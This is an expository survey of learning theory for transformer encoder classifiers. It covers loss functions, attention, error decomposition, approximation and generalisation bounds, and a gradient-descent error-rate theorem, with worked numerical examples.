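# Provable learning guarantees for transformer classifiers trained by gradient descent

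## The learning problem and the transformer encoder

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017. A transformer encoder is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a new sequence of the same length. A token may be a word, part of a word or a patch of an image, and the network receives it as a list of numbers. After one layer of the encoder, each token's list also reflects the other tokens in the sequence. To make an encoder into a classifier, one adds a final step that reduces its output to a single number, whose sign gives the class. For example, a positive number could mean that a film review is favourable and a negative number that it is unfavourable.

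A program starts the weights of such a network at random values and improves them by gradient descent, a long series of small corrections that lower a measure of error on labelled examples. A learning guarantee is a theorem that bounds how often the trained classifier will mislabel new sequences, given assumptions about the data and the network. Kohler and Krzyżak (2024) note in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized Transformer classifier* that engineers usually train an encoder on unlabelled text before adjusting it to the labelled task, but their theorem, like most others, starts from random weights.

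### Classifying a sequence

An input X consists of l tokens x₁, …, xₗ, each a vector of d numbers, and its label Y is either 1 or −1. The learner has n labelled examples, drawn independently from the same distribution as the new cases it will later classify. Nearly all the theory assumes this, although real data meet the condition only roughly. For example, two reviews by the same critic are not really independent.

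The posterior probability m(x) is the chance that the label is 1 given that the input is x. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 where m(x) is at least 1/2 and −1 elsewhere. No classifier has a lower misclassification probability, but the Bayes classifier still makes errors. Where m(x) = 0.9, for example, it predicts 1 and is wrong one time in ten. The fair measure of a trained classifier is therefore its excess error, which is its misclassification probability minus that of the Bayes classifier. Statisticians have long known that no method can guarantee that excess error shrinks at a given rate for every distribution, so any guarantee of a rate needs an assumption about the data, such as smoothness of m(x).

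Counting mistakes gives gradient descent nothing to work with, since a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count where it was. The common substitute is the logistic loss,

log(1 + exp(−y f(x))),

where f(x) is the number that the network puts out and y is the true label. An undecided output of 0 costs 0.69. An output of size 3 costs 0.05 if its sign is right and 3.05 if it is wrong. The function with the lowest expected logistic loss is f(x) = log(m(x)/(1 − m(x))), which is positive exactly where m(x) exceeds 1/2, so its sign reproduces the Bayes classifier. At m(x) = 0.9 it equals 2.2. As m(x) approaches 1 it grows without limit, and no network with bounded output can match it there.

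Coming close to the lowest loss is good enough, thanks to an inequality that Kohler and Krzyżak take from work by Tong Zhang in 2004:

excess error ≤ √2 · √(excess logistic loss).

The printed constant, 1/√2, is too small. Suppose m(x) = 0.6 for every input and f(x) is just below zero everywhere. The classifier then errs 60% of the time and the Bayes classifier 40%, so the excess error is 0.20. The excess logistic loss is about 0.0201, and its square root is 0.142. Multiplying by √2 gives 0.201, which just covers the excess error, but multiplying by 1/√2 gives only 0.100. The mistake doesn't change any rate of convergence. The square root matters more, because halving the bound on excess error requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter.

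### One encoder block, step by step

An encoder stacks several blocks of the same design, each with its own weights. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the vectors that enter the first block must carry their positions with them. Kohler and Krzyżak, for instance, append to each token a string of l zeros and ones in which the single 1 marks its place, plus some empty slots for later calculations. Call the vectors that enter a block z₁, …, zₗ. Three weight matrices Q, K and V turn each of them into a query, a key and a value:

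qᵢ = Q zᵢ,  kᵢ = K zᵢ,  vᵢ = V zᵢ.

The inner product sᵢⱼ = ⟨qᵢ, kⱼ⟩ scores how much token i should draw on token j. Softmax attention converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and averages the values with them:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢₗ)),

oᵢ = aᵢ₁ v₁ + … + aᵢₗ vₗ.

Kohler and Krzyżak instead use hard-maximum attention, which keeps only the token with the highest score. Practitioners usually divide the scores by the square root of the key's dimension before applying softmax. In *On the Convergence of Encoder-only Shallow Transformers*, Wu, Chrysos and colleagues (2023) explain that dividing by the dimension itself, as is also common in theory, makes all scores shrink to zero in a very wide network with random starting weights, so softmax attention becomes a plain average.

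As an invented example, let the three tokens be z₁ = (2, 0), z₂ = (0, 1) and z₃ = (1, 1). Let Q halve every vector, K leave it unchanged, and V subtract the second coordinate from the first, so the three values are 2, −1 and 0.

| Token | Query | Scores for tokens 1, 2, 3 | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2, 0, 1 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 1.24 |
| 2 | (0, 0.5) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.233, 0.384, 0.384 | 0.08 |
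| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.384, 0.233, 0.384 | 0.53 |

In the first row, the exponentials of 2, 0 and 1 are 7.39, 1 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the weights. If Q were ten times larger, token 1 would have scores 20, 0 and 10 and would put a weight of 0.99995 on itself. Softmax attention with large weight matrices thus puts almost all its weight on a single token.

A block runs several such calculations side by side, each with its own Q, K and V. These are the attention heads. Kohler and Krzyżak stack the heads' outputs into one long vector, while Deora, Ghaderi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Optimization and Generalization of Multi-head Attention*, add them up and divide by the square root of the number of heads. A residual connection then adds the block's input back to the heads' combined output, here oᵢ again, and a small feedforward network processes each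 token separately, with a residual connection of its own:

yᵢ = zᵢ + oᵢ,

zᵢ′ = yᵢ + W₂ σ(W₁ yᵢ + b₁) + b₂,

where σ replaces negative numbers by zero. The vectors zᵢ′ enter the next block. Practical encoders also rescale the vectors between these steps (layer normalisation), which the formulas here leave out.

After the last block, pooling averages the output over all tokens to produce a single number. Another common design puts a classification token at the front of the sequence and reads the prediction from that token alone. With pooling, and without the residual and feedforward steps, the three-token example gives f(x) = (1.24 + 0.08 + 0.53)/3 ≈ 0.62. The predicted label is 1, and the logistic loss is 0.43 if that label is correct and 1.05 if it is wrong.

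### Gradient descent on a loss that is not convex

Collect all the weights in one long vector θ and write L̂(θ) for the training loss, the average logistic loss over the n examples. Gradient descent repeats the update

θ ← θ − η ∇L̂(θ),

where the gradient ∇L̂ points in the direction of steepest increase and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent computes the gradient from a few randomly chosen examples at a time, which is cheaper and right on average. Projected gradient descent follows each step by moving θ to the nearest point of some permitted convex set. Theorists also study two idealised versions: gradient flow, in which the step size tends to zero, and descent on the expected loss, as though the sample were infinite. A result about the second kind leaves the effect of a finite sample for a separate argument.

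If f(x) were linear in the weights, L̂ would be convex, or bowl-shaped, and gradient descent with suitable steps would approach the lowest value. In a transformer, weights multiply other weights, which is enough to make L̂ non-convex. The smallest case is f(x) = u·v·x, with one value weight v, one output weight u and a single example x = 1, y = 1. The settings (u, v) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give f = 1 and a loss of 0.31. At their midpoint, (0, 0), f = 0 and the loss is 0.69, but a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, because changing either weight alone leaves the product at zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) state more generally in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* that convergence to a point where the gradient vanishes does not bound the gap to the lowest loss.

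Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* that softmax attention makes the loss non-convex even when the linear output step is fixed and only the attention weights are trained. With two tokens, for example, this happens because an attention weight is an S-shaped function of the difference in scores, flat at both ends.

The training loss keeps some convexity, and proofs rely heavily on it. When a network's output is a weighted sum of many subnetworks with fixed parameters, the logistic loss is convex in the coefficients of the sum. Having many heads also brings the loss closer to convex. Deora and colleagues show that the most negative curvature of the training loss is no worse than a multiple of L̂ divided by the square root of the number of heads. The multiple depends on the size of the weights, so the bound weakens if they grow large.

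### What merging two matrices changes

The scores depend on Q and K only through the product QᵀK, so many theorists replace the pair with a single trainable matrix W. They often also merge the value matrix with the output weights that follow it. Deora and colleagues do both. Wu and colleagues merge the value matrix with the feedforward matrix and warn that training the merged matrix is not the same as training the two matrices jointly.

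Replacing QᵀK with a free matrix W only slightly changes the set of functions that the network can represent. In practice, engineers give each head short queries and keys, which limits the rank of QᵀK but not that of W. Deora and colleagues concede that the replacement sacrifices some generality.

Merging two weight matrices into one changes how the model trains. Suppose w = a·b, and let g be the slope of the loss in w. A gradient step on w changes it by −ηg. A step on a and b separately changes their product by about −ηg(a² + b²), so the product changes slowly while the factors are small and faster as they grow. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, prove the matrix version of this for gradient flow, provided that the two factors start in balance. They also trained one-layer models on an artificial next-token task until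 the loss was close to zero, with the query-key and value-output pairs each either merged or separate. All the models predicted well, but the one with both pairs separate made many of its correct predictions with little attention on the informative tokens, while merging the value and output matrices led to attention concentrated on them. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites a similar comparison by Zhang and colleagues for a simplified attention without softmax, where merged and separate matrices also followed markedly different training trajectories.

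Training a merged W can also lead to a different solution from training separate Q and K. For binary classification with one attention layer and a fixed output step, Tarzanagh and colleagues analyse the attention weights that minimise the training loss as the limit on their size is lifted. The direction of a merged W tends to the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared singular values). With separate Q and K, the direction of their product tends to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of singular values). A matrix with singular values 3 and 4 has Frobenius norm 5 and nuclear norm 7, while a matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 5 has both norms equal to 5. Training separate matrices therefore tends to favour low-rank solutions. *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* (2024) notes that implementers ordinarily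 train queries and keys separately. A theorem about a merged W therefore concerns a somewhat different algorithm from the one that people run.

### Three meanings of "all weights are trained"

In its weakest sense, the phrase means that the algorithm updates every weight matrix. Wu and colleagues study regression with squared loss and update the query, key, value and output weights at every step.

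Updating the weights does not ensure that they move far from their starting values. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) coined the term lazy training for the case where a model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. The training loss can then go to zero while the weights hardly change. Theorists describe such training with the neural tangent kernel, a kernel built from the network's gradients at the starting weights. Some matrices can also move farther than others. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) analyzes training from small starting weights and finds that the value and feedforward matrices grow substantially during the first stage, while the query and key matrices keep roughly their original scale.

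The strongest sense is that the guarantee would fail if the weights were frozen. This test has to be applied to each group of weights separately, since freezing the whole network would break any guarantee. Kohler and Krzyżak's classifier meets the weakest sense but not the strongest. They update the weights inside their transformers, but remark that their theorem also holds if gradient descent updates only the coefficients that combine the transformers' outputs.

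*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) gives a case where both the attention and the output weights must be trained. A one-head transformer must decide whether a string over an alphabet of d symbols contains a particular symbol s, which the learner does not know beforehand. For any fixed output weights, there is some s for which no attention weights bring the expected squared loss below a certain positive constant. The same is true if the attention weights are fixed and the output weights are trained. The result depends on the network being small. With d heads, one attending to each symbol, the attention can stay fixed and training the output weights is enough. Even so, only a theorem of this kind supports the claim that a classifier needed to learn its attention.

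### Three sources of error

In a hypothetical task, the Bayes classifier mislabels 5% of new sequences, and the encoder with its best possible weights mislabels 6%. With the weights that best fit the training sample, the encoder mislabels 9%, because the sample is finite and partly misleading. Gradient descent stops short of those weights and produces a classifier that mislabels 11%. Its excess error over the Bayes classifier is 6 percentage points, of which 1 is approximation error, 3 come from the finite sample and 2 come from imperfect optimisation.

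This split measures every term by performance on new data. It follows Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet, and *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) sets it out. The last term can be negative, since a classifier that fits the sample less closely sometimes predicts better. Most proofs use a variant that refers to the training loss, which gradient descent lowers. Jiao and colleagues define optimisation error as the training loss reached minus the lowest attainable training loss, so it is never negative. They define generalisation error, which they call statistical error, as the largest gap between training loss and expected loss over all networks that the design allows.

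The three combine in a few lines. Let L be the expected loss, f the trained network and g the best network of the given design. Then

L(f) − L(g) = [L(f) − L̂(f)] + [L̂(f) − L̂(g)] + [L̂(g) − L(g)].

The first and last brackets are each at most the generalisation error, and the middle one is at most the optimisation error. Adding the approximation error, which is the distance from L(g) down to the lowest expected loss of any function whatever, gives

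excess loss ≤ approximation error + 2 · generalisation error + optimisation error.

With logistic loss, the square-root inequality then turns this into a bound on excess error. Some proofs replace the lowest attainable training loss with the loss of a chosen reference network. Deora and colleagues choose one whose weights are not too far from their initial values. They therefore don't have to find the true minimum, but the final bound is only as good as the reference network.

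None of the three terms is hard to make small on its own. A larger network lowers the approximation error, but it also widens the class over which the largest gap is taken, so bounds based on counting weights become vacuous once the weights far outnumber the examples. Limiting the size of the weights can keep the generalisation bound useful, but the network that approximates well must then respect those limits, and gradient descent must find one as good within them. A full guarantee needs all three bounds to hold for the same network design and the same limits on its weights.

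## Guarantees that assume the best fit has been found

Many theorems about transformer classifiers do not cover gradient descent. Some bound the approximation error by constructing weights that approximate the target function well. Others bound the generalisation error for all weights within some limit. Together, these bounds give a guarantee for a hypothetical learner that always finds the weights with the lowest training loss.

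### What an encoder can represent

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) prove in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* that encoders can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a bounded domain to within any tolerance, measured by average distance. Each block needs only two heads, with queries, keys and values of a single number each, and a feedforward layer of four units. The encoder must also add a trainable position vector to each token. Without these vectors, it can only approximate functions for which reordering the input tokens merely reorders the output tokens in the same way.

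The proof builds a transformer that acts as a giant lookup table. It divides the range of every input number into intervals of width δ, which cuts the space of sequences into small cubes. Feedforward layers round each input to the corner of its cube. Attention layers then give each token a number that depends on the whole sequence, so the same word gets different numbers in different sentences. Further feedforward layers convert each number into the desired output.

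For l tokens of d numbers each, the construction needs on the order of l · (1/δ)^(dl) blocks. With ten tokens of two numbers each and δ = 0.1, that is about 10²¹ blocks. Yun and colleagues argue that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case, because a function that is merely continuous can take unrelated values in different cubes, and the network has to store them all.

The theorem shows that the approximation error can be made arbitrarily small if m(x) is continuous and the inputs have a bounded density. It does not provide a network of usable size, a number of examples sufficient to fill in the table, or a method for finding the weights. Proving a rate of learning requires a stronger assumption than continuity.

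### Smoothness and the hierarchical composition model

The usual assumption is (p, C)-smoothness. Write p = q + s, where q is a whole number (possibly 0) and s is above 0 and at most 1. A function m is (p, C)-smooth if all its partial derivatives of order q exist and satisfy

|∂^q m(x) − ∂^q m(z)| ≤ C ‖x − z‖^s

for all x and z. For p = 1, this means that the function's value changes by at most C times the distance moved. For p = 2, the same holds for its slopes.

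Assuming only smoothness gives weak guarantees for long inputs, because of the curse of dimensionality. Let D = d·l be the count of numbers in a sequence. For estimating a (p, C)-smooth function of D variables from n noisy observations, the best rate any method can guarantee for the squared error, called the minimax rate, is n^(−2p/(2p+D)). With p = 1 and D = 100, which corresponds to a very short text, the rate is n^(−1/51), so halving the error takes 2⁵¹ (about two million billion) times as much data.

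A hierarchical composition model avoids the curse by assuming that m is built from functions of a few variables each. At level 0, m(x) is just one of the input numbers. At level κ + 1,

m(x) = g(f₁(x), …, f_K(x)),

where g is a (p, C)-smooth function of K variables and f₁, …, f_K are all of level κ. The functions at different places may have different p and K, and 𝒫 denotes the finite set of pairs (p, K) that occur.

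For example, take eight input numbers and let

m(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈))).

Four functions each multiply two numbers. Two more each add two of the products, and a last one adds the two sums and applies the S-shaped curve. The combined function has eight variables, but each of the seven functions that make it up has only two.

For example, suppose that p = 1 and a table with cells of width 0.1 approximates each function. A table for a general function of eight variables has 10⁸ cells, while seven tables for functions of two variables have 700 cells in total. Errors in the inner tables pass through the outer functions, but a function with p = 1 magnifies them by at most a constant factor. Finer cells therefore improve the final accuracy at the same rate as for a single function of two variables. With D inputs there are about D such functions, so D affects the number of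 tables and the constants but not the exponent.

The argument works only if p is at least 1, because composing rougher functions can lose smoothness. For instance, on the interval from 0 to 1, the square root is smooth of order 1/2, but the square root of a square root is smooth only of order 1/4.

Every smooth m fits the model trivially with K = D, so the real assumption is that K is small. This is hard to check for text because nobody observes m(x) or the functions inside it.

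### A least-squares transformer classifier

Gurevych, Kohler and Şahin (2021) used this model in *On the rate of convergence of a classifier based on a Transformer* to prove an error rate for binary classification. They code the labels as 0 and 1 and use squared loss, so that m minimises the expected loss. Their estimate mₙ is the encoder that minimises the average of (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))² over the training sample, among all encoders f of a given design with at most Lₙ nonzero weights. The classifier predicts 1 where mₙ(x) is at least 1/2, which makes it a plug-in classifier, meaning one that uses an estimate of m in place of m.

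A good estimate of m gives a good classifier for a simple reason. The plug-in classifier and the Bayes classifier disagree at x only if mₙ(x) and m(x) lie on opposite sides of 1/2. The disagreement raises the chance of error at x by 2|m(x) − 1/2|, which is then at most 2|mₙ(x) − m(x)|. Averaging over x gives

excess error ≤ 2 · √(expected squared distance between mₙ and m).

If m satisfies a hierarchical composition model of finite level, the inputs are bounded and n is large enough, then

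excess error ≤ c · (log n)³ · max n^(−p/(2p+K)),

where the maximum is over the pairs (p, K) in 𝒫 and c does not depend on n. The number D does not appear in the exponent. With p = 1 and K = 2, the rate is n^(−1/4) apart from the logarithm, and halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data.

The exponent comes from balancing two errors. Gurevych and colleagues show that attention and feedforward layers together can reproduce piecewise polynomials, which approximate smooth functions well. Their hard-maximum attention also multiplies the selected value by its score, so it can form products of inputs. With about M nonzero weights, the squared approximation error is about M^(−2p/K). To bound the generalisation error, they extend a known bound on the VC dimension of neural networks. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible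 way. The generalisation error is about M/n. The two errors are equal when M = n^(K/(2p+K)), which makes each n^(−2p/(2p+K)). Taking the square root gives the rate for excess error.

For p = 1, K = 2 and 10,000 examples, the theorem requires a network with 100 heads per block and at most about 17,000 nonzero weights. The number of blocks need not grow with n. The learner has to know p and K to choose these sizes. The position code is a string of zeros with a single 1, and Gurevych and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for the position code that Vaswani and colleagues used.

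The bound describes how error falls as n grows, but it is not useful as a numerical guarantee. For p = 1 and K = 2, even if c were 1, the factor (log n)³ would keep the bound above 1, and therefore vacuous, until n reached nearly 10²⁰.

### Minimax rates for other tasks

The attention of Gurevych and colleagues differs from the softmax attention that people use. Lai and Sun (2026) remove this difference in *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression*, but for regression. Their observations are Y = f₀(X) + noise, where the noise is Gaussian and f₀ is smooth of order p in all D variables. They take the softmax transformer with the lowest squared training loss and cut off its output at a known bound on f₀. With high probability its squared error is at most a constant times

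n^(−2p/(2p+D)) · (log n)².

This is the minimax rate up to the logarithm, so no method can do substantially better for this class of functions. The class includes functions without compositional structure, and the exponent again contains the full dimension D. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, which class labels do not have, so it does not directly cover classification.

The rate also does not show how large the construction is. The number of attention layers equals the number of tokens. The number of heads does not grow with n, but it exceeds 3^D, which is more than 10⁴⁷ for D = 100. The number of attention weights also stays fixed, and almost all the growth with n is in the feedforward layers, whose number of weights rises as n^(D/(2p+D)).

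Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) study classification with several classes in *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation*. In-context learning means a trained model learns a new task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. Each input is a prompt with N labelled examples of a task and one unlabelled case. The training sample contains T such prompts, each from its own task, and the correct label for each unlabelled case. The model is a transformer with hard-maximum attention, followed by a feedforward network that outputs a probability for each class.

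Their measure of error is the excess of the expected logarithmic loss over the lowest possible, with very large log-ratios capped. If the true class probabilities are smooth of order p and rarely close to zero, this excess is at most of order

T^(−2p/(2p+D)),

apart from logarithms, where D now counts the numbers in a whole prompt. Liu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order for every possible method. "Rarely close to zero" means here that the chance of a class probability below t is at most proportional to t. Under weaker versions of this condition they have an upper bound, but the optimal rate is unknown.

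More examples in the prompt make this guarantee weaker. With three features and two classes, each example takes up five numbers. A prompt with ten examples and one new case has D = 55, and one with twenty examples has D = 105. For p = 1, the exponent falls from 2/57 to 2/107. The guarantee is relative to the best possible prediction from the same prompt. That prediction improves as the prompt gets longer but also becomes harder to learn, so the weaker guarantee does not mean that longer prompts lead to worse predictions.

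Liu and colleagues prove the same rate for ordinary feedforward networks that take the prompt as input in the form of one long vector, so the rate is not evidence that attention helps.

| Work | Task | Attention | Error measure | Rate, without logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurevych and colleagues | Binary classification | Hard maximum, multiplied by the score | Excess error | n^(−p/(2p+K)) |
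| Lai and Sun | Regression | Softmax | Squared error | n^(−2p/(2p+D)) |
| Liu and colleagues | In-context classification | Hard maximum, multiplied by the score | Capped excess logarithmic loss | T^(−2p/(2p+D)) |

### Rademacher complexity and norm-based bounds

Gurevych and colleagues bound the generalisation error by counting weights. For networks with more weights than examples, the usual measure of flexibility is Rademacher complexity, which theorists can bound through the size of the weights instead. Take the inputs x₁, …, xₙ, replace their labels with random signs σ₁, …, σₙ, each 1 or −1 with equal chance, and see how well the best function in a class F matches them:

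Rad(F) = (1/n) · E[ max over f in F of (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) ].

If F contains only one function, the complexity is 0, because random signs cancel on average. If F can produce every pattern of signs on the sample, the complexity is 1. If F contains just the constant functions 1 and −1, the better of the two matches slightly more than half of the signs, and the complexity is about 0.08 for n = 100.

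Trauger and Tewari (2023) recall the standard link to generalisation in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*. If the loss never exceeds c, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the class satisfies

|expected loss − training loss| ≤ 2 · Rad + 4c · √(2 log(4/δ)/n),

where Rad is the complexity of the class after applying the loss. With c = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term alone is 0.12.

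One can bound the complexity of a transformer by limiting the norms of its weight matrices and finding the covering number, which is the number of networks needed to come within ε of every network within those limits on all inputs in the sample. A bound from counting parameters typically has the number of weights as a factor and the norms inside a logarithm, while a norm-based bound has the norms as a factor and at least some of the dependence on the number of weights inside the logarithm.

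Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) proved such a bound in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*. The difficulty was keeping it from growing in proportion to the number of tokens per sequence, l. With softmax, if no score changes by more than η, the attention weights change by at most 2η in total, however many tokens there are. It is therefore enough to approximate each token's score well, and the n sequences contain n·l tokens. The covering number of a class of matrices with bounded norms grows slowly with the number of vectors on which the approximation must hold, so the final bound grows only as √log(nl). With 10,000 examples, going from 100 to 10,000 tokens per sequence raises it by about 15%. This holds for fixed position vectors, but if the learner also trains them, the logarithm of the covering number may grow in proportion to l.

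Trauger and Tewari proved bounds that do not depend on sequence length. Suppose the absolute values of the entries of each token vector sum to at most b. Every token is then a weighted average of vectors with a single nonzero entry, b or −b, so a matrix that approximates another well on these vectors does so on every possible token. A vector and its negative give the same error, so only d vectors need to be checked, where d is the token dimension, however many examples and tokens there are. Trauger and Tewari also proved similar bounds under other limits on tokens and matrices.

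Edelman and colleagues also show that encoders with small weights can represent a useful class of functions, those whose label depends on only s of the l bits in the input. One attention layer can pick out the s relevant positions, and a feedforward network can compute the label from them. The norms of the attention matrices need to grow only in proportion to s and to log(ls). The feedforward weights may need norms that grow like 2^s, unless the label depends only on how many of the s bits are 1. For small s, the approximation and generalisation bounds hold under the same limits on the weights, as a full guarantee requires.

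In an experiment, transformers were trained to recognise when three hidden bits of a random string are all 1. The number of examples needed grew more slowly than the length of the string. With 400-bit strings, a network overfitted when trained on 100 examples but learned the rule when trained on 200.

Trauger and Tewari ran a similar test with the majority vote of nine hidden bits, using 300 training strings and lengths from 20 to 200. Neither the gap between training and validation loss nor the total size of the weights showed a trend with length. This supports the predicted independence of length, but the test measured the gap itself, not the bound.

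### Whether the bounds are small enough to use

The value of the bound is a problem even for one layer. In one version of Trauger and Tewari's result, the leading term is proportional to

b · √(2 log(2d² + 1)) / √n,

where b limits the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the merged query-key matrix. Take d = 64, n = 10,000, and set the other norm limits and the unspecified constant to 1. For b = 1 the term is 0.04, which would be fine. But the matrix has 4,096 entries, and if they are typically around 0.1 in size, b is about 410 and the term is 17. The network's outputs are at most 1 in this example, so its Rademacher complexity cannot exceed 1 and the bound is empty.

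The bound can also grow exponentially with depth. Edelman and colleagues write that this need not happen if the largest singular value of each weight matrix is at most 1, but Trauger and Tewari's reworking of the same theorem does not support this. In their version, each further layer multiplies the bound by a factor that includes 1 + 4β, where β limits the largest singular value of the query-key matrix. If β and the other limits are all 1, the factor is five per layer. Going from one layer to twelve then multiplies the bound by 5¹¹, or about 49 million, and offsetting this requires about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as many examples.

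In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) use a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to weights with random noise added. Before training, one fixes a probability distribution over weights, such as a Gaussian centred at zero with standard deviation σ. After training, one places a Gaussian of the same width around the learned weights θ. The generalisation bound grows with the distance between the two distributions, measured by ‖θ‖²/(2σ²). A larger σ reduces this distance but raises the training loss by about σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures of the loss in all directions, which they call sharpness. Noise raises the loss less in flat regions, which allows a larger σ and a better bound.

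Their targets are functions of l bits that add up ω parities with positive coefficients, where each parity depends on r of the bits and ω is at most l. The task is regression with squared loss. They write down explicit weights for a small transformer that computes the target exactly. Its first attention layer averages the r relevant bits, a feedforward network turns the average into a parity, and a second attention layer adds up the parities. The bound on the expected loss, averaged over the noise in the weights, has the form

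σ² · (O(ωr³) + P) + 2 · √( (Σ²/2n) · ( O(r³ + ωr log² l)/(2σ²) + log(1/δ) ) ).

Here Σ measures the spread of the loss over inputs, and P is the extra sharpness when noise moves the weights away from the explicit solution. The guarantee is weaker for targets with more parities or more bits per parity.

The theorem assumes that the learned weights fit the training data perfectly and have no larger norm or sharpness than the explicit solution. Lintilhac and Shaikh acknowledge that this does not follow from minimising a weighted sum of loss, norm and sharpness, since a lower value of one can offset a higher value of another. They checked the assumption by training two-layer, one-head transformers on strings of 20 bits, with 8,192 examples and 11 random targets for each combination of r and ω. The learned weights had norms and sharpness roughly a hundred times smaller than the explicit ones.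 The generalisation gap also grew with r and ω, as the bound predicts. Training failed for parities of more than five bits.

With r = 2 and ω = 10, they report a bound below the trivial value at 8,192 examples. This bound is not fully proven, because they replaced the proven limit on P with an estimate from experiments on the explicit solution. With the proven limit, the bound needs about 2 × 10⁹ examples to fall below the trivial value, enough for a learner to see each of the roughly one million 20-bit strings almost two thousand times. This toy problem is the only case with a bound below the trivial value, and neither the norm-based nor the PAC-Bayes results here give a useful number for an encoder of realistic size.

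### The best fit and the trained network

Gurevych and colleagues define their classifier as a minimiser of the training loss, but no known algorithm is guaranteed to find this minimiser in a reasonable time. This is the main gap, and better constants would not close it. They state that they ignore gradient descent because it is poorly understood even for simpler networks. The limit on nonzero weights adds to the difficulty, since the learner must also choose which weights to set to zero, and ordinary gradient descent doesn't do that.

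Gurevych and colleagues note that their theorem for an exact minimiser still holds if the training loss is above the minimum by a term of order 1/√n. But with noisy labels the minimum is unknown and usually not zero, so the training loss does not show how close a classifier is to it. Lai and Sun also analyse an exact minimiser. Liu and colleagues include the optimisation error as a separate term in their bound, but assume it is as small as the rate they want to prove.

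The norm-based bounds apply more widely because they hold for every network whose weights are within the limits, including one trained by gradient descent. If that network has low training loss and small weights, the bound applies, though it may be loose. But the bounds come without a proof that gradient descent reaches a low training loss while keeping the weights within the limits.

No proof can show that gradient descent finds the best fit for every task that an encoder can represent and learn from few examples. Suppose the label is the parity of 10 hidden bits in a string of 100. A small encoder can represent this function. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose the 10 bits, but each example rules out about half of the wrong choices, so about 50 examples are usually enough to identify the right one. Yet Edelman and colleagues point out that full-batch gradient descent needs on the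 order of l^s steps to learn the parity of s hidden bits in a string of length l, which here is 10²⁰. They saw transformers learn parities of three bits in strings of up to 20, where l^s is at most 8,000. The proof of a guarantee for a trained classifier has to cover the training algorithm, as Kohler and Krzyżak's does for gradient descent.

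## An error rate for a classifier with every weight updated by gradient descent

In December 2023 Kohler and Krzyżak posted a theorem, revised in June 2024, that bounds the approximation, generalisation and optimisation errors together for a transformer classifier trained by gradient descent. Earlier work on ordinary feedforward networks had often covered only some of these errors. In *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026) recall several proofs that gradient descent reaches the lowest training loss in a very large network, and a later result that networks found this way do not generalise well. Other proofs bounded the generalisation error of trained networks but left out the approximation error.

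### An average of many transformers

The classifier is not a single encoder. It consists of K_n transformers of the same design, which all read the same input and work in parallel. If f₁, f₂, … are their outputs, the combined output is

f(x) = w₁ T(f₁(x)) + w₂ T(f₂(x)) + … ,

with coefficients wₖ that are never negative and add up to at most one. The function T cuts off any output above β or below −β, where β is a constant multiple of log n.

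For example, if n = 10,000 and β = log n, then β is about 9.2. If three transformers output 14, −2 and 3, truncation changes the 14 to 9.2. With coefficients 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the combined output is 4.6 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 4.5, so the prediction is 1.

Truncation is needed because the logistic loss has no upper limit, so a single misclassified example with a huge output could dominate the training loss. When outputs are kept between −β and β, the loss on any example can't be much more than β. Truncation makes the approximation only slightly worse, since an output of 9.2 already corresponds to a probability of 0.9999 for label 1, and β grows with n.

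The restriction on the coefficients controls the generalisation error through the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the classifiers can match random signs. The match is linear in the coefficients, so putting all the weight on the right single transformer matches the signs as well as any permitted average does. Averaging therefore leaves the complexity at the level of a single transformer, however large K_n is. This argument would fail if the coefficients could take any size.

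### Hard-maximum attention

Inside each transformer, attention works as in the least-squares classifier of Gurevych and colleagues. Token i finds the token j with the highest score sᵢⱼ, takes its value vⱼ, and multiplies it by the score:

oᵢ = sᵢⱼ · vⱼ, where j is the token with the highest score.

In the earlier example with three tokens, the first token had scores 2, 0 and 1, and the values were 2, −1 and 0. Softmax attention gave an output of 1.24. Hard-maximum attention selects token 1 and gives 2 · 2 = 4.

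For example, a head can use this to help multiply a number a = 0.3 in token 1 by a number b = −0.5 in token 2. Suppose the query of token 1 is (a, 10) and every key is (1, 0), except the key of token 2, which is (1, 1). The position code makes such keys possible. Token 2 then has the highest score, 10.3, while every other token scores 0.3. The head multiplies the highest score by the value b and outputs 10.3 · (−0.5) = −5.15. A second head can supply 10b = −5, and subtracting it leaves ab = −0.15.

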